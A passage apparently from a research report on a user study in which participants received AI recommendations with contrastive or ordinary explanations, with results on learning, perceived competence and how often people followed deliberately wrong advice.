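As with GPT-2, people's impressions were a poor guide to how much they benefited. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned. The contrastive advice did make them feel freer to make their own choice than the ordinary advice.

Contrastive explanations didn't help participants notice bad advice. The AI system was designed to be wrong in about three out of ten cases, and participants followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the advice was wrong, they chose the best exercise in 14% of cases, compared with 29% for people who got no advice on the same characters. In these cases the program had used an even worse exercise as the foil, so the explanation included true reasons for preferring the recommendation but left out the best exercise.
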